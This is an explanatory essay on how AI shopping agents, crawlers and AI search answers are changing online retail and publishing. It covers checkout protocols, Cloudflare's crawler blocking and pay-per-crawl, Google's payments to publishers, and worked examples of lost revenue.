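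OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. The shop supplies its product list, with prices and stock. When a user decides to buy, ChatGPT sends the order to the shop's server, which replies with the total including delivery and tax. After the user confirms, the shop receives a payment code that works only at that shop and only up to that total, so ChatGPT never hands over the card number. The shop can accept or refuse the order, and it remains the seller, responsible for delivery and returns.

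Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, produces signed digital records of what the user authorised, which help settle who is responsible if an agent buys the wrong thing. The Universal Commerce Protocol, from January 2026, covers the sale from finding a product to support after the purchase. Google developed it with companies including Shopify, Etsy, Target and Walmart, and uses it for purchases in AI Mode and the Gemini app.

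Under all these arrangements, a shop keeps the sale and the customer's details but loses the visit to its pages. PPC Land quotes Chris Jones of PSE Consulting, who found that almost all the merchants his firm spoke to were keen to take part. The analyst Eric Seufert is more sceptical, because he thinks agents conflict with retailers' wish to control the relationship with customers and to sell advertising based on what they know about them. Both may be right about different shops, because few retailers have an advertising business like Amazon's.

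ChatGPT's own checkout didn't last long in its original form. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout alongside its protocol, starting with Etsy's American sellers. In March 2026 it said the first version had not been flexible enough and that merchants could use their own checkouts instead, while ChatGPT focused on helping people find products. A Walmart executive told *Wired* that month that customers were about three times less likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT than after clicking through to Walmart's site. So shoppers still had a use for a shop's own pages, at least when they already knew the company and had an account with it.

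### How reliable agents are, and how many there are

A task on a website consists of many small steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil it. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and never recovers from an error, then

chance of finishing = pⁿ

for a task of n steps. With p at 99%, a 15-step task succeeds 86% of the time and a 45-step task 64% of the time. Small improvements in each step therefore make a large difference to long tasks.

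Agents have improved quickly. Online-Mind2Web tests agents on live websites with tasks such as finding a product that meets several conditions. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its GPT-5.4 model completed about 93% of the tasks, compared with about 71% for the agent in its Atlas browser. It has released stronger models since. Scores on such tests don't show how often an agent buys what its user wanted, because the tasks state every condition in advance and rarely involve spending money. A person who asks for a cheap water filter may care about the brand without saying so. Web pages can also contain text that misleads an agent.

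Agents' share of website traffic is harder to establish. TollBit, which helps websites charge AI companies, found that AI bots made about one in every 31 visits to its customers' sites at the end of 2025, up from one in 200 at the start of that year. Most of these visits come from programs that fetch pages for answers or training, rather than from agents carrying out tasks. The count also misses any agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser. Amazon had to investigate its own traffic to find Comet, and outside firms are unlikely to do better, so published figures probably understate the number of agents.

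How agents choose products matters as much to a shop as how many agents there are. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and had models from several companies pick products in it. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels to measure how each affected the choice.

The models responded to prices, ratings and reviews in the same direction as people do, but by very different amounts. All of them favoured the top row of products, but different models favoured different columns. They chose products labelled "sponsored" less often and products endorsed by the shop more often. A small change to a product's description, written to suit the model, could greatly increase its sales.

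The agents' tendency to avoid sponsored products would worry Amazon more than the lost views do, because advertisers would be paying for a label that reduces their sales. However, the results differed between models and changed when a company updated its model, so a seller can't rely on any one preference for long. An ordinary shop has thousands of customers with different tastes, but if many of them use the same agent, a single update could move a large share of its sales to a competitor.

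### Whether websites become suppliers of data

Some people in the industry expect agents to reduce websites to sources of data for AI companies. The argument has four premises:

1. People will hand over a growing share of what they do on websites to agents.
2. An agent needs the facts on a page, such as a price or a measurement, and has no use for its design, advertisements or recommendations.
3. Most websites pay for their facts with income that depends on people looking at the rest.
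4. A website that refuses agents will lose out to one that accepts them.

The conclusion is that users will deal with the agent's maker, and websites will have to rely on income from supplying data or filling orders.

The evidence for the first premise is still thin. Agents have become much better at these tasks, but ChatGPT accounted for only about one in 3,300 online purchases in the year to July 2025, and OpenAI was disappointed with ChatGPT's checkout. The second premise holds for products like water filters, but less well for clothes, holidays and other things people enjoy choosing. The fourth premise is true of most shops, but Amazon is betting that customers would rather give up the agent than Amazon.

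Websites differ most on the third premise. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shop and a blog each get 1,000 visits and earn 3 cents in advertising per visit. The shop also sells something to 3% of visitors and makes $8 on each sale.

shop's income = 1,000 × (0.03 × $8 + $0.03) = $270

blog's income = 1,000 × $0.03 = $30

If agents replace all these visitors and buy at the same rate, the shop's income falls to $240, and it would need 12.5% more orders to make up the difference. The blog earns nothing, however many agents come. A retailer that depends on sales can therefore welcome agents, but a site that depends on advertising has good reason to fear them. Amazon sells both goods and advertising, which helps explain why it resists agents when other retailers don't.

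The main reply to the argument is that agents may find small sites that people would have missed. A person comparing water filters might open three pages before giving up, while an agent can check 40 shops in a few minutes, including those far down the list with poorly designed websites. If one of those shops has the right filter at the lowest price, it gets an order it would otherwise have missed. Small Spanish newspapers gained readers from Google News for a similar reason.

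This could well happen, but only if three demanding conditions are met. The agent has to look beyond the first few results, and in the experiment by Allouah and colleagues the models favoured the top row, much as people do. The shop also has to be visible to the agent, which is easier for merchants on a platform such as Shopify, which can connect thousands of shops at once. Finally, the agent's maker has to keep ranking products by how well they suit the user. OpenAI and Google both sell advertising, so they have a reason not to.

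Even if the reply is right about shops, it does little for the sites that help people choose what to buy. The agent may read a blogger's comparison of ten filters and then order the best one from a shop with no connection to the blogger. The shop gains a customer, but the blogger loses the advertisement view and the affiliate commission, and earns nothing from the comparison unless the agent's maker pays for it.

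## Charging AI systems for access to websites

An AI company could pay a blogger who compared water filters each time its software fetches the comparison, or each time the comparison contributes to an answer or a purchase. Companies are testing both kinds of payment. To charge for fetching, a site has to recognise automated visitors and block those that don't pay.

Automated programs overtook people in May 2026 and make about 57% of web requests, according to *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (Rijo, 2026). Cloudflare had expected this to happen more than a year later. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, expects programs to make 1,000 times as many requests as people within five years. If people's requests stayed the same, automated requests would have to nearly quadruple every year to reach that ratio. The 57% is a poor guide to how much AI companies might owe,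 because it also includes requests from ordinary search crawlers and monitoring tools.

### Asking, identifying and blocking

Since 1994, site owners have used robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. A rule can name one crawler, so a newspaper can exclude OpenAI's GPTBot and admit Googlebot. Compliance is voluntary, and a crawler that ignores the rules can still fetch the page. The internet standard that formalised robots.txt in 2022 states that its rules are not a form of access control.

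A site that wants to enforce its rules has to know who is visiting. The user-agent string is weak evidence because any program can copy another's, as Comet copied Chrome's. In *Introducing pay per crawl*, Cloudflare (2025) describes a stronger check that uses a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth:

1. The crawler's operator creates two linked cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other.
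2. It registers the address of the public key with Cloudflare.
3. The crawler uses the secret key to sign each request. The signature in Cloudflare's example expires after an hour.
4. Cloudflare checks the signature against the public key. An impostor without the secret key can't produce a valid one.

Only operators who want sites to recognise them will sign their requests. Cloudflare has to detect the others by their behaviour. Agents that work inside a customer's own browser are among the hardest to detect.

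On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers on new sites unless the owner allowed them. A year later it announced a stricter default, under which it would block "mixed-use" crawlers on pages with advertising from 15 September 2026. These crawlers collect pages both for search and for AI training or agents. The new default would apply to new customers, new sites and everyone on a free plan, according to *Нова політика Cloudflare змушує компанії зі штучним інтелектом платити видавцям за контент* (Сизов, 2026).

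In September, Cloudflare dropped its planned block on Googlebot, which crawls for both search and AI training (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, but fewer than 1% refuse search crawlers. For crawlers that sites depend on, Cloudflare now turns the training blocks into a robots.txt rule, which crawlers can ignore. Microsoft's Bing plans to honour the rule from early 2027.

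### A price for each page

Pay-per-crawl, which Cloudflare launched as a private test in July 2025, lets site owners charge crawlers instead of blocking them. The owner sets one price for the whole site and decides for each crawler whether to admit it free, charge it or block it.

Suppose a gardening blog charges crawlers 2 cents a page. A crawler requests a page and gets the reply "402 Payment Required" with the price. Code 402 has been in the web's protocol since the 1990s, but hardly anyone had used it. If the crawler repeats the request with a line accepting the price, Cloudflare delivers the page and records the charge. A crawler that offers up to 5 cents in its first request gets the page immediately and still pays only 2. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the blogger.

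If a crawler's operator has no payment arrangement with Cloudflare, charging the crawler has the same effect as blocking it, except that Cloudflare tells the operator it could pay. According to PPC Land, Googlebot was among the crawlers that website owners could choose to charge at launch. A blogger who charged Googlebot would drop out of Google's search results if Google refused to pay.

A single price also means that AI companies pay as much for a contact page as for a months-long investigation. Cloudflare acknowledged this limit and suggested that sites might later vary their prices by type of content or by how many people use the AI product.

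Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and others backed in September 2025, gives sites a common format for their terms. Other websites and AI companies can read these terms, unlike prices that exist only in Cloudflare's system. The site's owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a licence file. The file can offer the pages for free or require credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time an AI answer uses them. Version 1.0, from December 2025, also lets a site allow its pages in ordinary search but not in AI answers.

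The RSL Collective, a non-profit organisation, aims to negotiate for many sites at once, as music-rights societies do for songwriters. This could help a blog that no AI company would bother to contact. But an AI company can ignore RSL terms, like the rest of robots.txt, unless the site can also block its crawler.

### How much AI companies take and send back

Publishers justify charging partly by the ratio of pages a company's crawlers fetch to visits the company sends them. inblog's *Pay Per Crawl*, a glossary entry from a company that sells blogging software, gives figures from Cloudflare's traffic data for the first quarter of 2026. The last column is calculated from these figures.

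| Company | Pages fetched per visit sent | Visits per 100,000 pages fetched |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Googlebot) | about 5 | 20,000 |
| OpenAI | about 1,300 | 77 |
| Anthropic | about 24,000 | 4 |

Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so it has an interest in reporting large ratios of pages crawled to visits sent. Its figures probably also overstate the imbalance, because a visit from a chatbot's phone app often carries no record of where the reader came from, and Cloudflare can't credit it to the AI company. But even if OpenAI had sent ten times as many visits as Cloudflare counted, its crawlers would still have fetched 130 pages for each visit.

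Google sends many visits to publishers because its main product is still a page of links. Its low ratio doesn't show how many more visits it would send without AI Overviews, and doesn't mean that Google treats publishers better than the others do.

The ratios show an imbalance, but not how much money would correct it. No public figures seem to exist for what publishers have earned from pay-per-crawl. Cloudflare has since moved towards other ways of charging, which suggests that charging per crawl wasn't enough.

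A weakness of charging per fetch is that an AI company can fetch a page once, keep a copy and use it in many answers. Under Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), which entered public testing on 30 September, AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles the billing. Charging per use more closely matches what publishers lose, because readers stay away when an answer appears, regardless of when the page was last fetched. But it depends on honest reports from the companies that owe the money.

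Cloudflare's other new product is meant for agents as well as crawlers. The company has opened a waiting list for a service that lets owners charge for any page, dataset or online tool behind its network (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). The buyer's software would pay in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. An agent with a small budget could then pay the blogger for the filter comparison before buying the filter, though the agent's owner would have to accept paying to read the open web.

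### Google's payments

A Google spokesperson said in October 2024 that the company would not share advertising revenue with publishers cited in AI Overviews (Fortune, 2024). Google has since begun paying some publishers in other ways. The counts for the first two programmes below come from *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, a June 2026 post by Erickson, a vice president at Google.

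| Programme | Size | What Google pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Extended News Previews | More than 5,500 European publications | Showing press content in Search, including in AI features |
| News Showcase | More than 2,800 partners in 33 countries | Publishers' participation in a news product |
| News AI pilot | More than 400 publications | Extra content rights for new AI features |
| AI contribution pilot | About 100 publishers | Significant contributions to AI answers |

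The News AI pilot began in 2025 with partners including the *Washington Post*. It had just over 200 publications in June 2026 and passed 400 in October, when CNN, the *Financial Times* and Axios joined, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google's AI news program* (2026). One company can own dozens of publications, so the pilot probably includes well under 400 publishers.

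Google has not disclosed how much it pays. *Google ニュース「News AI pilot program」世界400以上のメディアに拡大* (石井, 2026) describes Google's tests of article summaries on publications' pages in Google News and of customisable audio briefings. Google promises clear credit and direct links in these features. At least part of the money therefore goes towards new products, and it is unclear whether any of it compensates for clicks lost to AI Overviews.

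Publishers in Google's AI contribution pilot can earn money when their pages contribute to answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Gemini app. Those that Google admits accept the terms in Search Console, the dashboard that also contains the opt-out, and can leave at any time. *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces Google's help text, which limits payments to pages that significantly influence the answer while the model is writing it. Pages that Google uses afterwards to confirm a fact or provide a link earn nothing.

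A site can therefore appear among an overview's sources without being paid. Agnoli and colleagues suspected that Google's model may sometimes write a health answer first and look for links later. If so, publishers of the linked pages would get few clicks and no money, while a page that shaped the answer could earn money without a visible credit. Publishers can't check, because the dashboard shows them a monthly total and some history but not how the total was calculated. One publisher described it as "quite black box" in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026).

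The amounts vary widely. One early participant earns more than $1 million a year, and another made $50,000 to $60,000 within a few months of joining. Smaller sites earned less than $1,000 over several months. These figures are from The Information, quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*. That headline overgeneralises, because The Information reported 0.1% only for several small and midsize sites, and as an upper limit.

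Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the pilot looked like a "legal fig leaf". Small payments could help Google tell courts and regulators that it compensates publishers, while Google alone decides what their work is worth. Google calls the pilot an early experiment in rewarding good content, in addition to the traffic it already sends. The pilot could be both a real experiment in pricing and useful to Google in court.

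### What replaces 1,000 lost visits

This example uses mostly invented figures. Suppose a blog earned $10,000 a month from advertising before AI Overviews, at 3 cents a visit, which means it had about 333,000 visits a month. If 40% of those visits came from search and AI Overviews removed 15% of the search visits, the lower estimate from the randomised experiment, the blog would lose 20,000 visits and $600 a month.

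Suppose also that the blog has 500 pages and that five AI companies each fetch every page once a month, paying 1 cent a page. Godberry Studios, which sells scraping software, says 1 cent is Cloudflare's minimum price. The table bases Google's payments on the 0.1% limit that The Information reported for small and midsize sites.

| Income | Per month | Per 1,000 lost visits |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising on the lost visits | $600 | $30 |
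| Paid crawls (2,500 at 1 cent) | $25 | $1.25 |
| Google's contribution payments | under $10 | under $0.50 |

The two payments together replace less than 6% of the loss. To cover the whole loss with crawl fees alone, the blog would have to charge 24 cents a page ($600 ÷ 2,500), but an AI company could probably find the same gardening advice elsewhere for free.

Revenue estimates based on current crawl ratios are probably too high. At 1 cent a page, 24,000 fetches would bring in $240 for every visit that Anthropic sent. But companies crawl this heavily because it costs them little, and if they had to pay for each fetch, they would have good reason to fetch pages less often and keep copies.

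A fee per answer follows the loss more closely. In the experiment, an overview removed about 0.25 clicks per search, so 1,000 lost visits correspond to about 4,000 searches with an overview:

fee per answer = $30 ÷ 4,000 = 0.75 cents

The websites that lost clicks on that search would share the 0.75 cents. People in the experiment clicked on an advertisement about 0.02 times per affected search, or 80 times in 4,000 searches. If Google earned $1 per click, which is another invented figure, it would take in $80 and have to pay the websites $30 of it.

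Google could afford the fee but has little commercial reason to pay it. Overviews did not visibly increase advertising clicks in the experiment, so the fee would come out of what Google already earned from the search. In AI Mode, where Google earns less per search, the same fee would take a larger share of that revenue.

### The loop that publishers fear

If AI answers depend on pages that publishers write, payment for access affects more than publishers' finances. Publishers fear that fewer visits will reduce their income, that they will then be able to fund less new writing, and that AI systems will give worse answers because they have less to draw on.

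There is strong evidence, including a randomised experiment, that AI answers reduce visits to websites. For sites that rely on advertising, fewer visits lead almost directly to lower income, though subscriptions and licensing can soften the loss.

There is much less evidence that lower income reduces new writing. Stack Overflow's contributors are unpaid, so its decline doesn't test this link. The job cuts at Business Insider and The Planet D don't show how much less readers had to read as a result. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman, 2025) found no evidence so far that AI was replacing editorial jobs at news publishers. Editorial and content jobs had risen as a share of the publishers' new job advertisements. The paper's data end before the steepest falls in search traffic.

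Nobody seems to have shown that a lack of new pages has made AI answers worse. The effect would be hard to see, because better models can improve answers even while the sources decline. It should appear first in answers that depend on local news and product tests, where a model can't infer the facts without a source.

A loop of this kind need not end in collapse. Suppose each round of losses causes a further loss r times as large. Then

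total loss = first loss ÷ (1 − r)

If overviews remove 15% of visits and r is 0.1, the total loss settles at about 17%. If r is 0.7, it reaches 50%. No study has measured r. Some readers should also go back to websites if they notice that the answers are worse, which would slow the loop, but the experiments on trust suggest that many wouldn't notice.

Boaz Taitler and Omer Ben-Porat modelled a similar process in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2025). The title refers to a result in traffic theory that adding a road can make every journey slower. In their model, people choose between an AI system and a human forum such as Stack Overflow. The forum becomes less useful as people leave, and the AI system needs new material from the forum to stay up to date. Even though each person chooses sensibly, everyone can end up worse off than if the AI system had not existed.

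In *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (2025), the same researchers found a possible remedy that doesn't involve payment. An AI company can sometimes earn more in the long run by holding back on new topics, so that people ask the forum and create material the company will need. This works only if the company gains enough from that material. A rival that always answered could take its users and learn from the same forum posts. Both papers are theoretical and describe forums rather than newspapers, so they show that the loop could harm everyone but not that it is doing so.

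### Who gains from tolls, and who gets shut out

Licensing has mostly rewarded large publishers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with its owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Large sites have more visits to lose, so paying them more isn't unfair in itself. But in Google's contribution pilot, the publisher paid more than $1 million a year also gets a larger share of its revenue from the pilot than the small sites do. In the pilot's favour, Davies and Guaglione report that it has appealed more to small and midsize publishers than to large ones, and it has spread well beyond news.

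Radsch has a more basic objection, which she and Karina Montoya set out in a report on the licensing market. The companies that reduce publishers' traffic also set the terms for using publishers' work, and Google can do this most easily. Pay-per-crawl lets publishers set the price, but this gives them little leverage over Google while fewer than 1% of Cloudflare's sites are willing to block search crawlers.

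Blocking can also hurt the site that does it. Zhao and Berman estimate that large publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost 14% of their human visitors compared with those that didn't. This is surprising because chatbots send publishers few readers. The publishers chose whether to block, so some other difference between the two groups may explain part of the fall.

Restrictions aimed at AI companies have also affected archives and researchers. In August 2025 Reddit began restricting which of its pages the Internet Archive could preserve for the public, because AI companies had been taking Reddit's posts from the archive. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that within a year new restrictions had closed off about 5% of C4, a large collection of web text that researchers use, and more than 28% of its most important, actively maintained sources. Robots.txt gives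 website owners no simple way to refuse commercial AI companies and still admit university researchers.

Charging crawlers may affect new search engines most. Site owners admit Googlebot because they need the visitors Google sends, but a start-up can't send visitors until it has built an index. If it had to pay the 1-cent minimum for every page, fetching one billion pages once would cost $10 million, while Google would fetch the same pages free. Cloudflare lets owners admit any crawler without charge, but many owners never change a default setting, so a default meant to make AI companies pay could protect Google from new competitors.
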